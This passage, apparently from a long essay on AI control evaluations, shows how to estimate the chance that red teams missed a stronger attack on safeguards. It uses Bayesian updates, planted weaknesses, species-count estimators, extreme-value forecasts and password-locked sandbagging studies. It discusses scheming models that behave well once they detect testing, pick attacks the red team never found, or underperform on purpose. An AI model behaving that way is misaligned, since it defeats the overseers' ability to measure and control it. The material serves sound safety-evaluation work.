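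These figures don't account for the benefit of the red team's search, so none of them is yet a value for u. If the search were worthless, u would be at least 70%, before allowing for elicitation failures or deployment differences. With the example's other values unchanged, the overall risk would then be at least 2.13%, about three times the earlier 0.68%. Across the defensible range of starting values, the same calculation gives 1.26% to 2.71%.

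## How far a failed search lowers the probability that a stronger attack exists

If a good red team looks for a stronger attack and finds nothing, the starting probability of 70% should fall. The size of the drop depends on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that the red team would have found a stronger attack if one existed.

In 1,000 control evaluations like the one in the example, a stronger attack would exist in 700. A red team with a d of 90% would find it in 630 of those and miss it in 70. In the other 300, every search would fail because there is nothing to find. A stronger attack would therefore exist in 70 of the 370 failed searches, or 19%.

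Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write p for the starting probability. The chance that an attack exists and the red team misses it is p(1 − d). The chance that the search fails for either reason is p(1 − d) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − pd. Dividing the first by the second gives

P(attack exists | search failed) = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

The same rule is simpler in odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.7 to 3, which is 19% again.

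| Detection probability | Starting at 40% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 54% | 82% |
| 90% | 6% | 19% | 47% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

A mediocre search doesn't help much. To get from 70% to below 5%, a developer would need a d of about 98%.

Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* derives the same rule to work out when "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true. A failed search is some evidence that the thing doesn't exist, provided the search had a chance of finding it. Whether that evidence justifies confidence depends on both the starting probability that the thing exists and the probability d that the search would find it if it did. A high d can offset a high starting probability. In Dellsén's example, the thing exists with probability 80% and the search would find it 90% of the time, so a failed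 search lowers the probability to 29%.

The rule also assumes that the search really failed. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing applications built from AI agents, separates unsuccessful attacks from runs that provide too little evidence, because a timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted. Suppose a third of a red team's runs timed out, and a stronger attack was as likely to be in those runs as in any others. A d of 90% would fall to 60%, and the probability that a stronger attack exists would be 48% instead of 19%.

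### The search for a lost aircraft

People who look for lost ships and aircraft use the same calculation. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Searchers failed to find the wreck by looking for debris on the surface, listening for the flight recorders' beacons, and twice scanning with sonar. The analysts' paper, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), describes how they updated a map of probabilities after each failure, starting each time from the previous map. French investigators used the final map to plan the successful search of 2011.

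Each failed search lowered the probability that the aircraft was in the areas the searchers had covered well and raised the probability that it was somewhere else. The same calculation applies to red teaming, with kinds of attack in place of areas of seabed. The one difference is that the aircraft had to be somewhere, whereas the attack a red team is looking for may not exist.

Suppose the 70% is made up of a 50% chance that the stronger attack is a familiar kind and a 20% chance that it is an unfamiliar kind. The red team would find a familiar attack 95% of the time but an unfamiliar one only 20% of the time. After a failed search, the probability of a familiar attack falls from 50% to 5%, but the probability of an unfamiliar one rises from 20% to 33%. The total falls to 38%, and because most of that now comes from unfamiliar attacks, the red team should spend its next month on unfamiliar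 ideas.

The beacons caused a further difficulty, because failing to hear them was strong evidence about the wreck's location only if they worked. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), by one of the analysts, says that the searchers would very probably have heard properly working beacons. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that the successful search used different technology and did not rule out the area that earlier crews had covered.

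A red team's whole method can likewise be unable to find stronger attacks. Suppose a method finds 95% of stronger attacks if it suits the system and none if it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. Then d is 76% (80% × 95%), and repeating the search can never raise it above 80%. If the probability that a stronger attack exists starts at 70%, failed searches can't lower it below about 32% unless the team tries another method.

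### The evidence in a null result

A preprint by Kaur, from the research arm of the security company APIsec, gives a more general version of the update. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a system's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. The weight of a null result (an evaluation that produces no harm) is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a null result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. If the ratio is 1, the null result is no evidence either way. If it is near zero, the null result is strong evidence of safety.

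Write q₁ for the chance that the test procedure produces harm when the risk is elevated, and q₀ for the chance that it does so when the risk is acceptable. For n independent repetitions that all come out clean,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The analyst multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. The failed-search rule is the special case with one repetition, where q₁ = d and q₀ = 0, since nobody can find an attack that doesn't exist. In Kaur's version, q₀ can be above zero because a system with acceptable risk may still fail some tests.

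A high rate of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of a red team. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems. If it also succeeds against 10% of safe ones, a single null result lowers the probability in the example from 70% to 21%. If it succeeds against 85% of safe ones, a null result lowers the probability only to 61%. If it succeeds against 90% of safe ones, the probability stays at 70%, because the procedure fails equally often against both. Kaur chose these success rates to illustrate the formula, not to describe a real procedure.

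In a control evaluation, q₀ is how often the procedure raises an alarm about a system that is in fact acceptable. It rises when the red team has unrealistic advantages or the judge is too lenient. Readers need both q₀ and the success rate, so a developer who publishes only the success rate has not told them enough. Kaur accepts that q₀ is harder to estimate than the success rate, because it concerns systems that are in fact acceptable, and suggests using an upper bound to err on the side of caution.

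A fixed list of test prompts can also provide good evidence if the harm is common. Kaur considers whether a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, shows that the harm rate is half of some worrying level. If the worrying level is 1%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, which lowers a 70% probability of elevated risk to 15%. If the worrying level is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability only falls to 64%. At that lower level, it would take about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one run of the good procedure above, with its 90% and 10%.

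### What counts as one trial

The formula multiplies evidence across independent trials, so a developer can get almost any answer by miscounting the trials. A red teamer who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the result of the last, has run one trial. Kaur calls the whole sequence a campaign and counts a second trial only when someone starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting probes as trials.

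Wrongly treating probes as independent can make the probability that a stronger attack exists look far too low. Suppose an analyst gives each of a hundred probes a 5% chance of finding a stronger attack if one exists, and treats them as independent. The chance that they all miss it is about 0.6%, so d seems to be 99.4% and the probability that a stronger attack exists falls from 70% to 1.4%. But if every probe develops the same initial idea, and that idea has a 40% chance of leading to a stronger attack if one exists, d can't be more than 40%, and the probability is still at least 58%.

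The rule of three, the simplest calculation in Kaur's paper, also assumes that trials are independent. If an event never happens in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This is because an event with rate r fails to appear in n independent trials with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives r close to 3/n. Zero harmful outputs in 520 trials therefore gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For 2,100 trials the bound is 0.14%.

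Kaur assumes here that the trials are approximately independent and all have the same underlying rate. Test prompts are often not independent, because people write them in families from a few templates. If families have k members on average and the correlation within a family is ρ, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur recommends modeling the families statistically for any figure that a developer means to publish.

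Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The reported counts give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't include enough information to calculate the rate per response.

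A scheming model could make trials more dependent on one another than any template does. If it concludes once that it is under test and behaves well from then on, thousands of later trials reflect a single decision. Kaur points out that such trials can provide only a limited amount of evidence in total, however many the evaluators run.

The rule of three can help estimate m, but it can't bound the success rate of a strategy that nobody tried, so estimating d requires separate evidence.

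### Measuring detection with planted weaknesses

The most direct evidence is a positive control, a case with a known weakness that the search ought to find. Someone outside the red team plants a weakness in a copy of the safeguards without telling the team what it is, and the team searches as usual. After enough cases, the share of planted weaknesses that the team found is an estimate of d. Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities but almost never report how often their procedures detect those capabilities, and that without this rate a null result "cannot be weighed at all".

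Suppose the team finds nine of ten planted weaknesses. Laplace's rule, used earlier for past evaluations, puts the chance of finding the next one at 10/12, or 83%. With d at 83%, the probability that a stronger attack exists is 28%, compared with 19% when d is 90%.

Ten controls leave a lot of uncertainty about d. Under the assumptions of Laplace's rule, its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 98%. If the analyst had known d exactly, the 28% probability of a stronger attack could therefore have been anything from 49% to 5%. For a single evaluation, the analyst should still use the average value of d, because the chance of a miss is one minus that average. More controls can raise the average as well as narrow the interval. Even if the team had found all ten controls, d would be 92% and the probability of a stronger attack would be 16%. To get that probability below 5%, the team would need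 at least 43 controls and would have to find them all.

These figures are reliable only if the planted weaknesses are a fair sample of the real ones, which they probably aren't. Somebody thought of each planted weakness, and that person has likely read the same papers as the red team. The weakness that matters is one that nobody has thought of, and it remains after the developer's own testing, which will have removed many of the easy ones. A red team that knows it is being scored on planted weaknesses may also search for longer than it would in an ordinary evaluation, where there might be nothing to find.

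Suppose the red team would find 83% of the weaknesses that resemble the planted ones, but only 30% of stranger ones. If two thirds of the possible weaknesses resemble the planted ones and the rest are stranger, d is 66% and the probability that a stronger attack exists is 45%. The 30% is a guess, but using 83% for the stranger weaknesses as well seems hard to justify.

Better positive controls would reduce the need for guessing. An evaluator could reintroduce weaknesses from earlier systems that passed their tests but later turned out to be vulnerable, since at least one competent search missed those weaknesses. The red team must not already know about them, which is harder to ensure as more of them are published. Kaur's caution that a positive control's validity is "itself an assumption" would still apply. The running example will keep 28% as the probability of a search failure, the figure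 for a red team that found nine of ten controls, although the true probability could easily be higher.

### A second red team

A second team with the same d of 83% would lower the 28% to 6% if the two teams missed attacks independently.

Real teams are seldom close to independent. Teams whose members trained in the same place, or that use the same AI model to suggest attacks, tend to try the same things first and give up on the same things. Suppose 10% of stronger attacks lie in a blind spot the teams share, and each team's d is still 83% overall. Both teams then miss a stronger attack about 10% of the time, almost entirely because of the blind spot. The second team's failure lowers the probability that a stronger attack exists from 28% to only 20%, and failures by a third or fourth team with the same training would hardly lower it further.

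This is a stricter reading of Kaur's condition that repetitions share nothing. Two operators can have a lot in common even if they never communicate, so a new operator with a fresh seed satisfies the condition only nominally. A developer would usually do better to choose a second team that thinks differently from the first, even if it is slightly less skilled.

Positive controls, which are systems with deliberately planted weaknesses, can reveal some of the blind spots that two teams share. If both teams search the same ten systems and each misses the weakness in one, missing it in the same system suggests a shared blind spot. Positive controls can't reveal a blind spot that the people planting the weaknesses also have.

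### No alternatives and unconceived alternatives

Scientists often become confident in a theory partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Philosophers of science disagree about this inference, which closely resembles inferring from a failed search that a stronger attack is less likely to exist. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) set out to prove that failing to find an alternative can be evidence for a theory, even though the theory doesn't predict whether scientists will find one.

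Their proof uses the number of alternatives that could exist, which nobody knows. A separate variable represents how hard alternatives are to find, including the effect of the scientists' ability and resources. They assume that this difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. They call a theory adequate if it fits all past and future observations, and assume that having more alternatives never makes a failed search or the existing theory's adequacy more likely. They also assume that greater difficulty never makes a failed search less likely, and that once the number of alternatives is fixed, a failed search gives no further evidence about whether the theory is adequate.

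Having fewer alternatives to a theory never makes a failed search for them less likely, or the theory less likely to be adequate. As long as some decrease in the number of alternatives makes both more likely, failed searches and adequate theories are positively correlated, so learning that the search failed raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain of it.

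Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass. From the 1980s they believed that nothing else could account for the data. They expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence for the mechanism, but they were not as confident in any particular version of it.

The proof shows that the probability rises but not by how much. Dawid and colleagues concede that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may support that explanation more strongly. The same is true of red teams. Suppose an analyst thinks a red team is equally likely to be strong, with a d of 90%, or weak, with a d of 10%. After a failed search, the probability that no stronger attack exists rises from 30% to 46%, and the probability that the team is weak rises from 50% to 72%. The failure alone can't show which explanation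 is right, but testing the team on planted weaknesses would soon show whether it was weak.

*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) stresses that "confirmation" in this debate means only that a theory has become more probable, and that the theory still needs testing. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (Wolf, 2023) calls unconceived alternatives the argument's obvious vulnerability and says the argument needs support from other evidence. That evidence can include the past success of similar theories in the same field. Safeguards have a poor record, since most of the defences that researchers re-examined turned out to be breakable.

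The best-known argument on the other side rests on a similar record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the available evidence also supported one that nobody had yet conceived. Mechanics went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to its modern form, and at each stage the existing evidence already supported the later theories well. He infers that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* also applies the idea to methods, instruments and experiments. This brings it closer to attack strategies, because an attack is a method that a red team can fail to think of.

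An older argument was that theories generally have rivals that make exactly the same predictions. According to the encyclopedia, Philip Kitcher and others replied that the mere possibility of such a rival is no reason to suspend belief, and that critics should produce one. Someone could answer Stanford in the same way. This answer may be reasonable in physics, where a scientist loses little by using a good theory until a better one arrives. But a developer who waits for someone to produce the missing attack might learn of it only when the model uses it.

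Dellsén has a better reply to Stanford. Stanford's history shows that scientists often failed to think of rival theories, but it is weak evidence about a theory whose rivals they would by now have been much more likely to find. Dellsén lists four signs of a sensitive search: the subject isn't too alien to ordinary thinking, the searchers are willing to question what they accept, many people with the right skills are searching, and they have had a long time. He uses these signs only to rank searches, since he sees no way to turn them into a value for d.

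Most red teams would do badly on at least two of the four. A few dozen people working for some weeks is a small effort compared with the decades a scientific field may spend examining a theory, and an AI's best strategy may be unlike those people think of. Red teams' advantage over scientists is that they can measure d. Physicists can't measure how often they would notice a false theory of gravity, because no one can plant one in a world otherwise like ours.

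In the failed-search rule, Stanford's argument is mostly about p, the starting probability, and the no-alternatives argument is about the update. Both can be sound. If p is 99%, even a failed search with a d of 90% leaves the probability at 91%. Wolf reports a related objection from another philosopher, Menon, that the no-alternatives argument has a significant effect only for implausibly convenient starting probabilities. Dawid answered that successful research fields can plausibly justify such starting probabilities. A starting probability of 70% is well within the range where a good search makes a large difference.

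van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept this sort of evidence. The objection is weaker for a red team with positive controls, because the team's detection rate is an ordinary experimental result.

The assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty is a bigger problem for control. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) shows that a more general version of the theorem doesn't need it, so a failed search can still count as evidence when the two are related. But the relation affects the size of the update. When a developer fixes every weakness that the red team reports, fewer weaknesses remain, and those are the hardest to find. A d of 83%, measured with weaknesses planted in the first version of the safeguards, will probably be too high for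 the fifth, and the red team would need to plant new, harder weaknesses to find out by how much.

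## Estimating undiscovered attacks from the ones that were found

Planted weaknesses measure how well a red team finds things that somebody else has already thought of. The team's own discoveries are separate evidence of how many attacks it missed. If its searches keep ending at the same few strategies, there are probably not many left to find, but if almost every success is a new strategy, there are probably many more. Ecologists reason the same way when they estimate how many species they have missed.

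### The chance that the next find is new

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the basic estimate while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* now teaches it to software testers. Suppose a search has produced n finds, and f₁ strategies have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next find is new = f₁/n

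If we remove one find from the record, its strategy will be missing from the rest only if it turned up once. This is true of a share f₁/n of the finds, which is a good guide to how often a new find will use a strategy not already in the record.

In an invented example, a red team runs an automated search 60 times from scratch, and each run produces one working strategy. Together, the runs produce 20 different strategies.

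| Runs that found the strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The next run has about a 13% chance (8/60) of producing a new strategy. Any strategy stronger than those found so far would be new, so the chance of finding one on that run is at most about 13%.

The estimate works for any number of strategies, however common each one is, but it needs many finds, and they must be independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves an error bound that depends only on the number of finds, n, and cites Robbins's tighter bound of 1/n. Both bounds are on the average squared error, so by Robbins's bound the typical error could be as large as 13 percentage points with 60 finds, the same size as the estimate, and at most 1 point with 10,000.

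A red team planning its next month would also like to know how many new strategies to expect. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had a similar question in the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, when he wondered how many new species another two years would bring. If the next period of searching is as long as the first, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

where f₂ is the number of strategies found twice, and so on. For the 60 runs this gives 8 − 5 + 3 − 2 + 1 − 1, or 4 new strategies in the next 60.

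*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this estimate performs well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that. To forecast the next 120 runs, the formula multiplies each f by a power of two. The strategy that turned up 20 times contributes −2²⁰, which makes the forecast about minus one million new strategies. Smoothed versions reduce these terms, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses one to estimate a language model's unexpressed knowledge. Smoothing makes the forecast sensible, but a short search still contains little information about very rare strategies.

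### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have tried these estimates on a far larger scale than a red team could. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates test inputs, sometimes thousands a second, while other software checks for errors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each distinct behaviour of the tested program, such as a path through its code, as a species.

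Hamlet and Taylor argued that a fuzzer which finds no vulnerability provides no confidence that none exists, however long it runs. Böhme responded with an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input exposes an undiscovered bug. Such an input would also show a new behaviour, so the residual risk can't exceed the chance of a new behaviour, which the Good–Turing method estimates. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same bound for testing that has exposed no errors.

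Böhme checked the estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates' bias was reasonably low and fell as the number of inputs grew. This was surprising because the fuzzer was adaptive and built later inputs on earlier ones that had reached new code, so the inputs were not independent draws.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts, because the chance of reaching a given bug rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to that level.

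*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared estimates for eight programs with what happened as the fuzzer kept running. With a non-adaptive fuzzer, the Good–Turing estimate was usually too high. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of a new behaviour fell to 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours, but the estimate was still above that after 24 hours. The estimates were too high because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, and the estimator counted each piece as a separate discovery. Counting the inputs instead reduced the median error to about a fifth.

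With an adaptive fuzzer, an estimator that counted only discoveries made since the fuzzer last learned something was at least 100 times too low for every program. Two other estimators were too high, typically by factors of about 30 and 70.

A human red team is also adaptive, since its members build on what nearly worked earlier. Good–Turing is therefore better suited to repeated automated searches that share no information than to the log of one team's month of work, where its estimate could easily be too low.

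### The overlap between two teams

A developer with two red teams can use capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Team A finds 12 attack strategies. Team B works separately on the same safeguards and finds 10, including 6 that Team A also found. Team A therefore found 60% of Team B's strategies. If it also found 60% of all the strategies that exist, the total is 12/0.6, or 20. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ strategies with c in common,

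estimated total = n₁ × n₂/c

Between them the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different strategies, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

The formula is reliable only if the teams work independently, all the strategies are about equally easy to find, the safeguards stay the same, and someone can tell when two teams have found the same strategy. Even then, the estimate is imprecise. Five matches instead of six would raise the estimated total to 24, with 7 unseen, and seven matches would lower it to about 17, with 2 unseen. If there were actually 30 strategies, two teams that found 12 and 10 would still have at least six in common about 12% of the time.

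Good–Turing gives a different estimate for the same teams. Ten of their 22 finds were strategies that only one team found, which suggests a 45% chance that the next find is new. But with only two teams, this figure measures the share of one team's finds that the other team missed. If all 20 strategies were equally easy to find, 20% of a third team's finds would be new, because the first two teams missed 4 of the 20. The gap between the two percentages becomes negligible with many independent searches.

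The statistician Anne Chao derived an estimate that allows some strategies to be harder to find than others. For t teams or independent searches,

total ≥ number found + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂)

For the two teams, this gives 16 + ½ × 100/12, or 20.2. For the 60 automated runs, it gives about 26, of which the runs found 20. The right-hand side would be a fair estimate of the total if all the strategies were equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find, they are the most likely to have been missed, and the true total is higher. The bound holds on average, so a single estimate can exceed the true total by chance. The 20.2 provides little independent support for the capture–recapture figure of 20, because both come from the same counts.

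### From the number of attacks to their strength

The four unseen strategies matter only if at least one of them works better than the best one found. The simplest assumption is that strengths are exchangeable, meaning that how well a strategy works is unrelated to whether the team found it. Each of the 20 strategies is then equally likely to be the strongest, so the chance that the team missed the strongest is 4/20, or 20%. The failed-search rule gave a similar figure, 19%, for a red team with a detection probability of 90%, but both figures come from invented inputs, so the similarity is not evidence for either.

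The exchangeability assumption could be wrong in either direction. Red teams look for strong strategies and spend their time improving them, so the ones they find may be stronger than average. But the strong ones that remain after the developer's earlier fixes may be hard to find. If each unseen strategy were half as likely as each known one to be the strongest, the 20% would fall to 11%, and if it were twice as likely, the 20% would rise to 33%.

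The 20% includes cases where the unseen strategy is only slightly better, so an analyst also needs to estimate roughly how much better the best unseen strategy might be than the best known one.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme results

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many values. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. Under broad conditions, the part of a distribution above a high threshold has one of three shapes. It can have a hard upper limit, fall off exponentially, or be heavy, meaning that values far beyond the threshold remain fairly likely. An analyst fits a shape to the highest observations and extends it to larger values.

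Ten or so extreme observations are not enough to tell these shapes apart. The shape parameter is negative for a tail with a limit, zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the usual formula for the error in estimating it. If the tail is exponential and the analyst has ten values above the threshold, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, which covers all three shapes.

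Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, fix the shape in advance instead of estimating it. They wanted to forecast the worst query a model would meet in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each test query they estimated p, the probability that the model's answer would show some unwanted behaviour. Even if none of the sampled answers shows the behaviour, the differences in p are informative. They converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumed that among the highest scores

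log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Under this assumption, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If p is 0.1% for the worst of 100 queries and 1% for the worst of 1,000, the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

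The main experiment used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance. For each of four models, they then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

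The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below 2 percentage points.

The method did better in a second experiment, which covered 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that give a model its role). Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether each prompt led the model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

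These tests favoured the method because the test queries and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's responses. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave them to later work.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, objected that the earlier forecasts depended on hand-crafted proxies for harm. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query directly, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They report that extreme-value theory, applied to these estimates, accurately predicts the worst-case harm on new queries. But they also found that innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast may depend heavily on the wording of the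 test queries.

In a less favourable test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error.

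Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several sources. Random noise usually makes the forecast too high, while curvature in the tail can push it either way. If deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast tends to be too low. A better forecasting formula may not help in that case, because results on common inputs may contain too little information to predict results on the rare kind. They propose training the model until its failures follow the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. A developer should be wary of using this training on a model that might be scheming, since it changes the behaviour evaluators are trying to measure.

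In control, the rare kind of input corresponds to an unfamiliar kind of strategy. Sixteen known strategies are also far too few for this extrapolation, because the ten best would make up more than half of the sample. The method is more useful for one known strategy that the red team can run in thousands of slightly different settings. An analyst could then forecast its success rate in the most favourable setting that deployment is likely to provide, which would improve the estimate of m.

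### Why the estimates tend to be too low

Capture–recapture can be badly wrong because attacks that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are really 80 strategies. Eight are easy, and Team A finds 90% of them while Team B finds 80%. The other 72 are hard, and Team A finds one in 15 while Team B finds one in 20. On average, Team A finds 12 strategies, Team B finds 10, and they have 6 in common.

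These counts match those in the earlier example, so the formula again gives a total of 20. But the true number of unseen strategies is now 64 instead of 4, and if strengths are exchangeable, the chance that the strongest is among them is 80% instead of 20%. Chao's bound is correct, since the true total of 80 is more than 20.2, but it is not much help. The developer can't tell from the two lists of strategies which situation it is in, because both situations produce the same overlap.

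Similar training among the teams makes the underestimate worse. Exchanging ideas during the search would also inflate the overlap, so the teams should compare lists only at the end. If the teams instead divide the work and cover different ground, they will have few strategies in common and the estimated total will be too high.

The result also depends on what counts as one strategy. Sorting the strategies into broad families might give Team A six and Team B five, all of which Team A also found. The estimated total is then six, with none unseen. If evaluators count detailed variants instead, the teams might have 24 and 20, with only six exact matches. The estimated total is then 80, with 42 unseen and a 53% chance that the strongest is among them. Both ways of counting are valid, so the evaluators should choose one before they see the lists, and the person who matches the strategies should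 not know which team found which. The fuzzing results suggest treating everything that follows from a single new idea as one discovery.

Finally, all these methods treat discovery as random sampling, whereas a scheming AI would choose its attack. A bug triggered by one random input in 100 million adds almost nothing to a program's residual risk, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. A strategy that the red team's search would find once in 10,000 runs adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next run finds something new. The model might think of that strategy immediately, because it may search differently from the red team. It would then use the strategy whenever it was the best available, however many weaker ones the red team had catalogued. A strategy that the red team's search could never find would add nothing to any of these estimates.

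Low overlap is therefore much stronger evidence of a poor search than high overlap is of a good one. If the teams had found 12 and 10 strategies with only one in common, the estimated total would be 120, and the developer should keep looking unless the teams had deliberately divided the work. The actual overlap of six is compatible with a total of 20 strategies or 80, so the running example keeps the probability of a search failure at 28% instead of lowering it to 20%.

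## The chance that the tested model did not show its full ability

The 28% chance of a search failure covers only strategies that the red team never found. An elicitation failure can make the measured success rate too low even when the red team has the best strategy, because a model still has to carry it out.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. It can fall short because the prompts or tools are poor, nobody trained the model on the task, or the model ran out of computing power before it finished. The model may also be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

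### Tools and computing power

Better tools can greatly improve a model's test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had to make a piece of code run faster. With new scaffolding, it achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than double its result under the standard setup. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tooling had been limiting the model's performance.

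Too little computing power can also keep a model from showing its full ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. On most of the benchmarks, they allowed 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Larger budgets substantially improved results in some areas, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, but helped less in others. A fixed budget can also understate the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In another test, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), raising the budget from $5 to $10 per task increased Claude Opus 4.5's score from 11.0% to 19.2%.

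Evaluators can look for this shortfall by plotting the success rate against the budget. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget they tried, they have measured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is weaker evidence of a true limit, since McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit or poor handling of long tasks can also flatten it.

### Skills hidden behind a password

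Sandbagging is harder to measure, because a low score looks much the same whether the model can't do the task or won't. To address this, researchers train models to hide a skill that the researchers know is there. These models, called model organisms, serve as positive controls for elicitation, just as planted weaknesses do for a search.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. These skills were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

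The most effective method was fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples. A single good demonstration often restored most of the skill, though the multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. With enough demonstrations, performance without the password nearly matched performance with it on every task except explaining mistakes in code, where a large gap remained.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Demonstrations from a weaker model, however many there were, often left performance far below the password level. This is a problem for evaluators whose model may be better at the task than anyone who could demonstrate it. They could instead use reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own successful attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in two of the tasks but did poorly in mathematics,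 where too few of the model's visible attempts succeeded.

### An auditing game

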